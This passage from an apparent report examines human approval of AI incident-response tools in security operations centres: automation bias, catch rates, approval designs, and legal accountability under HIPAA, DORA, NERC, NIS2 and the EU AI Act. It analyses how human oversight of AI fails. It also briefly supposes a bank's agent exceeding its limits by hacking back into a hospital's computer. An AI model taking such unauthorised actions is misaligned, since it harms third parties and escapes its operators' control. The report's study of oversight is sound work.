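When the volume doubles, wrong actions more than triple because the analyst has no time to check the extra recommendations. On the worst day, the analyst stops one in ten wrong actions. A real attack is also most likely to be under way on days like that.

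The analyst can reduce the harm by checking recommendations about servers first. If ten of the 100 recommendations concern servers, this takes 80 minutes and leaves the uncaught errors among the laptops. Approving the laptop isolations without checking them catches no errors, so the bank might as well let the tool isolate laptops on its own, up to an hourly cap, and keep the analyst's time for servers.

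### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. An approval gate can prevent only the first kind. If the tool in the hospital case proposes isolating the file server but does not mention the two other servers the attacker reached, the manager has no wrong recommendation to reject.

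Heavy workloads make people less watchful. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They found that complacency arises when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Analysts work under these conditions on most night shifts in a security operations center (SOC).

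In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

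She also argues that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time, so people can become worse at catching a tool's errors as the tool improves. Suppose a new version of the bank's tool makes one wrong recommendation a day instead of five. At the old catch rate, 0.4 wrong actions a day would pass. If the analyst grows used to good recommendations and catches only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, 0.8 a day pass. The bank is still better off than before, but the analyst now stops an average of only one wrong action every five days.

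Skills also fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator who spends years monitoring may become an inexperienced one, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. She worried that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that later operators would never learn those skills. SOCs could face the same problem, because junior analysts learn by triaging routine alerts. If a tool takes over that work, in ten years the SOC may have few people who can tell when the tool is wrong.

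A skilled approver also needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The hospital's on-call manager, who answers the phone at 02:31, has only the analyst's account or the tool's output to go on.

Her paper argues from other people's studies of process control and aviation, so it explains how approval can fail but not how often it fails in a SOC. More recent experiments show the same problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

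These results may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of those that found it used paid online workers, who had little reason to care whether the answer was right. Among studies that gave experts a task from their own work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. SOC analysts are experts with a stake in the result, so they may show less bias than participants in the best-known experiments.

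Wrong AI recommendations can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. In security, about two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that AI guidance had misled their team in the past year.

### What analysts hand over and what they keep

Interviews give some idea of how SOC staff see the risk. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees all had experience with language models and included analysts, engineers, managers, CISOs and people who test defences by attacking them.

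The participants named 15 uses for language models. They considered writing incident reports valuable and feasible, and almost all found models helpful for summarising news about threats. One SOC was testing automated report writing when the researchers interviewed its engineer, and later put it into regular use. Most participants rejected language models for detecting attacks and analysing incidents, largely because a general model lacks information about the organisation. One manager's model, for example, kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious.

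Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in these interviews because participants feared it would lead to missed attacks, whereas earlier research on security operations centres (SOCs) had concentrated on false alarms. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one CISO said. Participants blamed over-reliance on time pressure, fatigue and lack of expertise, among other things, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager expected reviews to disappear gradually, with people skipping one because the tool had been working well, then skipping more when nothing went wrong, until the model was making the decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

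Some of the participants' remedies could make approval harder. A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and let a person decide. This would catch more attacks but give the approver more to check, and in the bank's case doubling the volume halved the catch rate. Some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others found models most useful for junior staff. If both are right, the analysts who benefit most from a model are the least able to judge its proposals.

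Thurner and colleagues recorded opinions, so their study can't show how often staff approve wrong actions. Some of the objections concerned uses that participants had only imagined. The sample was also mostly Western European and consisted of volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31 per cent of the queries, the analyst asked for help with a computer command, often to find out what it did. Another 22 per cent were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11 per cent concerned code. Most exchanges were short, and 41 per cent were one-off questions.

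The researchers conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. This fits what Thurner's participants said they wanted, but the study's set-up made this result likely. GPT-4 had no connection to eSentire's systems, and analysts could not submit confidential data, so they could hardly have asked it to decide whether a client was under attack. The analysts were also volunteers, 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly, and one sent about 600 of the queries. Analysts might develop very different habits with a tool that displays a verdict beside every alert.

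An analyst who makes the final decision can still be misled by a wrong explanation. For example, an analyst might ask what a command does, and the model might describe a command that deletes backups as routine maintenance. The analyst could then close the alert even though the model never recommended it. Singh and colleagues studied the analysts' questions but did not assess the model's answers, so their data don't show how often this happened.

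Summaries carry a similar risk, even though practitioners readily accept them. Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read. A manager who approves isolating a system after reading only an automatic summary can't notice what the summary left out.

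### An experiment with persuasive explanations

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), one of the few recent experiments with security analysts, tested how a tool should explain its recommendations. Its participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background, each triaged 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations. They saw four alerts with each style of explanation: a confidence display, a short written rationale, a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and a confidence display with an optional rationale.

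| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The written rationale was the fastest, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The "what would change" version might state that the alert would have had lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. It took about 4.5 seconds longer and led to correct decisions more often, but participants found it the most work. A SOC that chooses an explanation style because it helps analysts process more alerts could therefore end up with more wrong approvals.

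This is weak evidence about catch rates. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, and nobody was tested without an explanation for comparison. The results also don't separate alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends written rationales as the main style of explanation for junior analysts, even though it was novices who trusted them too much. Showing juniors what would change the AI's answer would probably be safer.

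There is little else to compare it with. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies have examined how such displays affect analysts' decisions. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model whose explanations vary.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The same design, used with SOC analysts and real alerts, would measure how often analysts reject wrong advice and how often wrong advice leads them to abandon a correct answer.

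### Designs that could raise the catch rate

Most of the evidence for better approval procedures comes from outside security:

| Design | Where researchers have tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | AI-assisted decisions in other fields | Longer investigations |
| Show evidence instead of a verdict | Related explanation styles, in Rajhans' small simulation | More reading for the approver |
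| Insert known wrong recommendations | Only a relative, with simulated attacks in a SOC | Distrust of a good tool |
| Second approver for severe actions | No direct test of the catch rate in a SOC | Delay and staff time |
| Regular practice without the tool | Laboratory tasks with automated systems | Slower work during practice |

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked for their own judgement before seeing its answer. Singh and colleagues add that this can also make people ignore good advice. The method takes much more time: if an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate an alert unaided, a shift has room for 24 investigations instead of 60 checks of the AI's answers. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.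 The bank could reasonably ask for analysts' own judgement first only when an alert involves a server.

Showing evidence means replacing "isolate this server, 96 per cent confidence" with the records behind it. For the hospital's file server, these would be the 01:48 sign-in, the rate of file changes, the ransom notes and the backup schedule. Singh and colleagues recommend this based on the questions analysts asked, but did not test it in a trial. The evidence has to be easy to check, because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, and can otherwise increase it. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, so a link to the original log helps an approver more than another paragraph of reasoning.

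Inserting known wrong recommendations is the only one of these designs that measures the catch rate directly. The bank could use wrong proposals the tool made during shadow running and block them from taking effect if the analyst approves one. If it inserts one each working day for 12 weeks and the analyst catches 36 of the 60, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points.

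*SAIBERSOC* (2020) tested a similar idea by injecting simulated attacks into a SOC and recording which ones analysts found. The odds of finding one of the attacks were about three times as high with the better of two configurations. The method can therefore reveal differences in how well analysts work, but the study did not test whether they would reject bad advice.

Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it. At the bank, one planted error a day raises the share of wrong recommendations only from 5 to about 6 per cent. But if the tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, planted errors would outnumber real ones by ten to one. Planting one a fortnight would avoid most of this problem, but the bank would then need more than two years to plant 60. The bank should also tell analysts that it runs such tests, since they will find out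 anyway.

A second approver helps most when the two people decide separately. If the second catches 60 per cent of the errors that the first missed, wrong actions fall from 2 to 0.8 a day. If the second sees the first approval and catches only 20 per cent, they fall only to 1.6. Someone with different knowledge is a better choice, such as a branch manager who knows that software is being installed that night. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that two people must agree before the SOC releases a new playbook, but releasing a playbook is less urgent than responding to an incident.

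Some participants would use a second AI model to check the first. Experiments by Tsegai and colleagues support this only if the second model works separately from the first, and even then they recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skill by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as a well-established way to prevent complacency. In a SOC, analysts could triage the first 20 alerts of each shift without the tool, then compare their decisions with its answers. This would also provide a regular sample of independent human judgements.

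Audits can make all of these designs more effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists two further measures: requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of approvals. Under time pressure, analysts may soon copy stock phrases instead of writing their own reasons, so the audit is probably more useful. It should also include rejections, because an analyst who rejects a correct recommendation to isolate a system leaves the attacker connected.

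### When approval costs more than it prevents

Critics of approval gates are right that people also make mistakes without AI. Suppose a tired analyst working alone chooses the wrong response in eight cases out of 100. The bank's tool would choose wrongly in five on its own and in two with an imperfect approver. Automation bias is therefore a poor reason to reject the tool. The strongest argument against approval is the delay it causes.

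One analyst in Thurner's study considered acting late a greater risk than acting wrongly. If a tool locks an account by mistake, an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another participant, the CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already let a language model automate parts of incident response, including triaging alerts about one account signing in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Bainbridge considers a reliable automatic response necessary in one situation, when a failure develops within seconds and no operator can work out what is happening. The 27-second intrusion that CrowdStrike reported would qualify.

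The earlier rule for acting before a person answers assumed that the person always decides correctly. If the approver catches only a share *c* of wrong proposals, approval prevents less harm, and acting at once is better when

*p* > *c* × *C* / (*c* × *C* + *D*)

where *p* is still the probability that the action is right, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *D* the damage avoided by not waiting. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the threshold for the medication server falls from 33 to 23 per cent, for the control-room workstation from 71 to 60 per cent, and for an ordinary laptop from 0.4 to about 0.24 per cent.

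An organisation that gives its approvers too many alerts and too little time lowers their catch rate, *c*, and can then use the formula to justify removing them. It should first find out what catch rate they would achieve with a manageable workload. The formula also doesn't suit actions that could injure someone, so a low catch rate doesn't justify letting a tool isolate the medication server without approval.

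Managers and doctors can sometimes give approval before an attack. If they agree which of the hospital's machines the tool may isolate at night, for how long and under what conditions, the tool can act within those limits without waiting for someone to answer the phone.

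## Who is accountable when AI recommends or performs a response

If an AI tool causes harm while acting within limits that managers approved in advance, the organisation that runs the essential service still answers to its regulator. The main cybersecurity laws for healthcare, finance and energy in the US and the EU don't let a hospital, bank or utility pass that responsibility to a tool or a supplier. A contract can settle who pays for the harm, and some suppliers have legal duties of their own, but neither replaces the organisation's duties.

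Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, so applying them takes some interpretation. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published case of a regulator penalising an organisation because an AI tool closed a real alert or carried out a wrong response. The three invented cases below show how the rules would probably apply, though a court could disagree.

| Rule | Who must comply | What starts the clock | Deadline |
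|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach rule | US healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | The breach is known, or would have been with reasonable diligence | 60 days at most |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Awareness of the incident, and its classification as major | 4 hours after classification and 24 hours after awareness, with fuller reports later |
| US banking agencies' notification rule | US banks | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours |
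| Part 500 | Firms licensed by New York's financial regulator | The firm determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| NERC CIP-008 | Companies that run the North American power grid | The company determines that the incident is reportable | 1 hour |
| NIS2 | EU energy companies, hospitals and others | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month more for the final report |

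These duties are binding, but guidance such as NIST's incident-response document and the nine agencies' advice on AI in industrial plants is not. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is also non-binding guidance and applies the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Following guidance can still reduce a penalty. A US law of 2021 requires the health department to consider, when it sets a HIPAA fine, whether the organisation had recognised security practices such as NIST's in place for the previous 12 months.

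### A closed alert that was a patient-data breach

At 03:12 on 3 March, an alert shows that a billing clerk's account has downloaded 4,000 patient records from a US hospital. The hospital's outside security provider uses an AI triage tool, which classifies the download as a routine monthly report and closes the alert. On 20 June, the police tell the hospital that the records are for sale.

The hospital and its security provider both answer to the Office for Civil Rights, the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces HIPAA, the federal law on health data. The provider is a "business associate" with its own duties under HIPAA's Security Rule because its tool reads logs that contain patient data. If the provider sends those logs to an AI company for analysis, that company probably becomes a business associate too.

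Under HIPAA, unauthorised access to unencrypted patient data counts as a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital can't show that here, so it must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. Because the breach affects at least 500 people, it must tell HHS at the same time. It must also tell the local media if more than 500 of those people live in one state. If the 60 days run from the police call, they end on 19 August.

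Investigators would probably ask for the closed alert, the evidence the tool examined, its stated reason for closing the alert, and the version and settings in use that night. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a law-firm briefing, advises companies to preserve agent logs, records of tool use and prompt histories. The advice covers incidents in which an AI system exceeds its limits, but the same records would help to explain a wrongly closed alert. If the provider deletes them after 30 days, they would be gone by June.

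The hospital's own records may matter more than the tool's documentation. The Security Rule requires a hospital to analyse its risks, regularly review records of system activity, document security incidents and keep the documentation for six years. If the hospital never considered that the tool might close an alert about a real breach, its risk analysis has an obvious gap. If it had specialists check a sample of closed alerts every week, it could argue that it took reasonable care and was unlucky.

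In a 2017 case that predates such tools, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle allegations that included a failure to review its access records. Someone had used a former employee's login for a year to reach the data of about 80,000 people. The regulator did not need to show that anyone at Memorial had seen the intrusion and ignored it. A hospital could be in much the same position if its AI closes alerts and no one ever checks a sample of them.

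HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, but it is not yet law. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the proposal would require an inventory of technology and end the distinction between "required" measures and "addressable" ones, which allow some judgement. It would also require business associates to tell a hospital within 24 hours of activating their emergency plans. HHS had aimed to finish the rule in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. A hospital signing a three-year contract today should therefore comply with the current rule and leave room in the contract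 for the new one.

### A blocked payment gateway

On the Saturday before Christmas, an AI agent at a bank in Frankfurt mistakes a surge in refunds for fraud and blocks the payment gateway at 14:05. Shops start to complain at 14:20, and staff reconnect the gateway at 17:20. Customers of the bank's New York branch use the same gateway.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. A bank that buys a technology service from another company stays fully responsible for complying with the law. The management body therefore can't avoid responsibility by telling the supervisor that the AI agent or its supplier made the decision.

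No attacker was involved, but DORA also covers unplanned failures. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds, which include more than two hours of downtime and failure of more than 10 per cent of the usual daily transactions. If 14 per cent failed here, the incident would be major even though the bank caused it.

The European Commission's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025) require the bank to submit its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies the incident at 16:30, the report is due at 20:30 on Saturday evening. Waiting until Sunday morning to classify it would delay the deadline by less than a day, because the 24-hour limit expires at 14:20 that day. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first one,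 and a final report a month later.

The US banking agencies' rule also covers accidental failures if they materially disrupt services for a material share of customers. If the bank determines at 16:30 on Saturday that the outage meets this test, it has until 04:30 on Monday to report it. New York's Part 500 is harder to apply. Its 72-hour reporting duty requires an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, or to disrupt or misuse it, and the bank had authorised the agent to block the gateway. A lawyer could argue either way, but reporting an incident unnecessarily would harm the bank far less than failing to report one when required.

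Part 500 also requires a firm's highest-ranking executive and its CISO to sign a statement each year that the firm complied in all material respects, or an acknowledgment that it did not. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years. In October 2024, New York's regulator published a letter on AI and cybersecurity that advises firms to include their own AI and their suppliers' AI in risk assessments. The letter explains how to apply Part 500 and creates no new requirements.

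US guidance on banks' use of models does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other agencies in April, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it also excludes fixed rules. Of the kinds of automation a SOC uses, only statistical detection clearly falls under it, so the guidance could cover only part of a single security product. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank faces no criticism merely for departing from it.

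Agents are still supervised despite this exclusion. The guidance tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need, and the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reads it the same way. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the three agencies, promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

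If a bank urgently needs to use a model before it has finished validating it, the guidance recommends paying closer attention to the model's limitations, telling those affected, and limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This advice would suit an agent well, and a bank that gives its agent a small loss budget while the evidence builds up does almost the same. The bank could follow the advice voluntarily and show supervisors the test results, the limits, and the minutes of the meeting that approved them.

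### An isolated control workstation

At 04:40, an AI agent at an electricity company detects an engineer's unusual but legitimate remote session and isolates a control-room workstation. Operators lose their view of several substations for 50 minutes, but the power stays on.

In the US, the company is accountable for complying with the mandatory reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can impose fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. NERC's CIP standards, which cover cybersecurity, also require the company to name a senior manager. That manager may delegate some decisions but must document the delegation.

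Reporting depends on what the team thinks has happened. Under CIP-008, a company must report a cyber incident within one hour of determining that it is reportable. Such an incident must involve a malicious act or a suspicious event. If the team concludes at 05:10 that an intruder disrupted the control system, it must report by 06:10. If it finds by then that the session belonged to an engineer, the outage was accidental and CIP-008 probably doesn't apply.

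A mistake may still need reporting under EOP-004, NERC's separate standard for grid events. One trigger is the complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes. The company then has 24 hours or until the end of the next business day, whichever is later, to report it. If the operators still had a second working screen, the loss would not be complete and the company would not have to report it under that trigger.

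The agent itself may fall under NERC's standards, which cover systems that monitor or control electronic access to the more important grid computers. An agent that watches those computers and disconnects them fits that description well. The company would then need to authorise and document changes to the agent's software. If the supplier replaced the underlying model without telling anyone, the company could be in violation even if the agent had made no mistakes. Auditors would want the change records, the agent's logs and the incident-response plan, and the company generally has to keep its evidence for three years.

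If the same thing happened at a European company, the main law would be the national version of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services. Managers must approve and oversee the company's security measures, and they can be liable if the company breaches the law. Any event that compromises data or a service counts as an incident, even without an attacker. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage to others. Fifty minutes without a view of several substations could well qualify. The warning due within 24 hours must state whether the company suspects a malicious act, so the company might have to report that its own tool is the likely cause before it knows why the tool failed.

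### Whether the EU AI Act treats these tools as high-risk

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For example, organisations that use these systems must keep their logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them. Most incident response tools probably fall outside this class, although an agent that can isolate a control workstation is a borderline case.

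The relevant high-risk category covers "safety components" of critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The tools in the hospital and bank cases are therefore outside it. (The Act also lists AI for emergency triage as high-risk, but that means sorting patients.) McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that the government must have designated the organisation using the tool as a "critical entity". The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

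A recital in the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) follow the recital and give examples of tools that are not high-risk. One example is a decoy system that neutralises attacks in real time, so taking action doesn't by itself make a security tool high-risk. Another is software that monitors an electricity grid's networks for intrusions, alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. The Commission repeats this second example on its help page, *Critical Infrastructure*.

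The agent in the electricity case does neither. Its purpose is still solely cybersecurity, which favours the exclusion, but its mistakes can take away the operators' control of physical equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthens the argument against the exclusion. It narrows safety functions to those of systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but it also adds a paragraph under which an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Because that paragraph is in an article, a recital can help to interpret it but can't override it under EU law.

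Whether the agent counts as high-risk would depend largely on the plant, because the draft guidelines take into account whether a backup system would prevent physical harm. A company with independent protection equipment therefore has a stronger case that its agent is not high-risk. The guidelines also assess linked components as a whole, so a supplier could not avoid the high-risk classification by selling monitoring and isolation as two separate products designed to work together.

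The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts date from May, before the EU adopted the new paragraph, and the Commission plans to finish them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). A separate route to high-risk status covers AI in products that need outside safety certification. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the draft names cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope under this route. An AI security function built into a medical device might therefore qualify, even though the hospital's triage tool would not.

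None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald explains that private companies' systems in use before the December 2027 date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear how often a supplier can replace an agent's model before that counts as a significant change. In the meantime, the company's duties under NIS2 apply whether or not its system is classified as high-risk.

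### When only the AI has seen the incident

The deadlines above start when an organisation knows, becomes aware of or determines something. In the hospital case, software had the evidence on 3 March, but no person knew about it until 20 June.

HIPAA comes closest to an answer. Its 60-day notification period starts on the day the hospital knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. Software is not a person under HIPAA, so what the tool detected probably doesn't count as the hospital's knowledge. But if a diligent hospital would have investigated a 3 a.m. download of 4,000 records, the period began on 3 March and ended on 2 May, and the hospital was already seven weeks late when the police phoned.

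The hospital's deadline for notifying patients also depends on the security provider's legal status. If the provider acts for the hospital and under its control, it is the hospital's legal agent and its knowledge counts as the hospital's, so the hospital's 60 days start when the provider learns of the breach. If the provider is an independent contractor, the 60 days start when it tells the hospital. Because the provider has up to 60 days to do that, patients could wait 120 days instead of 60. A contract that requires the provider to notify the hospital within 24 or 48 hours removes most of that difference.

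The word "aware" in the EU rules is vaguer. In a 2024 regulation applying NIS2 to managed security providers and other technology companies, the Commission explained that a company is aware once an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. The company must carry out that assessment promptly. EU data-protection authorities use a very similar test for breaches of personal data. A raw alert at 02:10 would not give that certainty, but an agent's completed investigation identifying the stolen account and three affected servers might.

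The US banking, New York and NERC rules use the word "determines", which leaves the most room for arguing that a person has to decide. The banking agencies also accepted that a bank needs a reasonable time to work out how serious an incident is. But the argument that a person has to decide gets weaker as the level of delegation rises. Suppose a bank allows an agent to "act and report". At 02:14 the agent concludes that an intruder is active and disconnects a payment server. The bank gave the agent authority to decide that an attack is real and to stop a service in response, so it would struggle to tell a regulator at 09:00 that nobody had yet determined anything.

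No court or regulator seems to have ruled on when an AI tool's finding makes an organisation aware of an incident. A cautious organisation could set its own rule in advance, for example that it counts as aware one hour after the tool reports a high-severity finding, unless a person has ruled the finding out by then. It should record both the time of the finding and the time it counts as aware. The rule would produce some unnecessary early reports, and it works only if someone is on duty to read the finding within the hour.

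Whether an organisation was reasonably diligent should depend on what it could have been expected to check among all its alerts, not on its tools' records alone. If a hospital's triage tool writes "possible data theft, 35 per cent" and then closes the alert, it leaves evidence that a hospital without the tool would never have created. Holding hospitals to every such record might lead them to buy tools that record less. One suspicious line among 955 closed alerts is also much weaker evidence of poor diligence than the same line among five.

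### Dividing responsibility with suppliers

One decision often involves three organisations: the hospital or bank, the security provider that watches its systems, and the company that supplies the AI. The hospital or bank always has legal duties. The security provider increasingly does too, since HIPAA binds it as a business associate and NIS2 regulates managed security providers directly. Under the US banking rule, a company that provides certain services to banks must notify them as soon as possible if an incident is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. The AI supplier may have no duty to the regulator unless it handles patient data or falls under another law.

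Contracts have to fill this gap, and DORA lists some of what a bank's contracts must contain. The supplier must help with an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical function, the bank also needs rights of access, inspection and audit, and a way to leave. An AI tool needs more specific terms, such as notice before the model changes, access to the logs behind each decision, and a deadline for handing them over. The bank should agree these terms before an incident, because four hours is too short to negotiate them.

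The bank may have no contract with the AI supplier, because its security provider chose the model. The provider then has to obtain the same rights from the supplier and pass them on to the bank. Even then, the bank may never see how the model works. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that suppliers often keep their code, data and methods secret, but it still expects banks to monitor how well purchased models perform. The guidance doesn't cover agents, which pose the same problem, probably in a more severe form.

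Contracts make the most difference to who pays for a mistake, usually in the supplier's favour. In an earlier example, wrongly isolating the payment gateway on the Saturday before Christmas cost $900,000. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees of $120,000, the bank bears at least $780,000 even when the supplier admits fault. Insurance may not cover the rest. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies while US lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025.

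A lawsuit over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 is testing contractual caps on a supplier's liability. Delta Air Lines claims to have lost more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike has argued that the contract limits its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to proceed, and caps often don't protect a supplier against such claims. An AI supplier that sent an untested model to every customer at once would face a similar argument.

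People injured by a defective AI tool may have a better claim than the organisation that bought it. New EU product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured because a defective tool disconnected a medication server could claim from the tool's maker without proving negligence, but would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A bank that had lost only money could not use these rules.

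Legal 500's alert points out that when an AI system acts beyond its limits, the organisation that developed or deployed it may be liable, as well as the one it harmed. Suppose the bank's agent tries to stop an attack by breaking into the computer it came from, and that computer belongs to a hospital whose systems the attacker had hijacked. The bank would then have to explain why it broke into a hospital's computer.

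### The analyst who clicked "approve"

The regulatory duties fall on organisations and their senior managers, but inside a company the blame can fall on more junior staff. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for it, despite having had little power to prevent it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

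One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a control-room light made it appear closed, and much of the blame fell on the operators. An analyst who approves an isolation after reading a tool's mistaken summary is in a similar position, having acted on wrong information and being the only person named in the log.

With approval gates, employees can be named as having authorised many actions. The overloaded analyst in the earlier bank example, who had 100 recommendations a day to approve, let through 730 wrong actions a year. If one of those actions blocked the payment gateway, the bank could truthfully report that a trained employee had authorised it, but the report would leave out the 99 other recommendations the analyst had to handle that day.

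A British case suggests that regulators hold senior executives accountable for supervising technology suppliers. After a failed computer migration in 2018 locked customers of the bank TSB out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main technology supplier properly. This is only one case, it did not involve AI, and Britain has unusually strict rules on individual bankers.

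Even if Elish is right, some analysts are still at fault. An analyst who has ten minutes, the full logs and a clear warning that the server is in use, but approves its isolation without looking, has made their own mistake. If analysts could never be at fault, they would have less reason to check. Responsibility should depend on how much control the person had, which the organisation can record at the time. A useful approval record would include what the tool displayed, how long the approver had, how many other requests were waiting, and whether the approver could access the underlying logs.

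It should also name whoever set the level of delegation and the analyst's workload. In the bank's case, that person decided that one analyst would approve 100 actions a day, and so had far more influence on the 730 wrong actions than the analyst who approved them.

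## Limiting, monitoring and withdrawing a tool in operation

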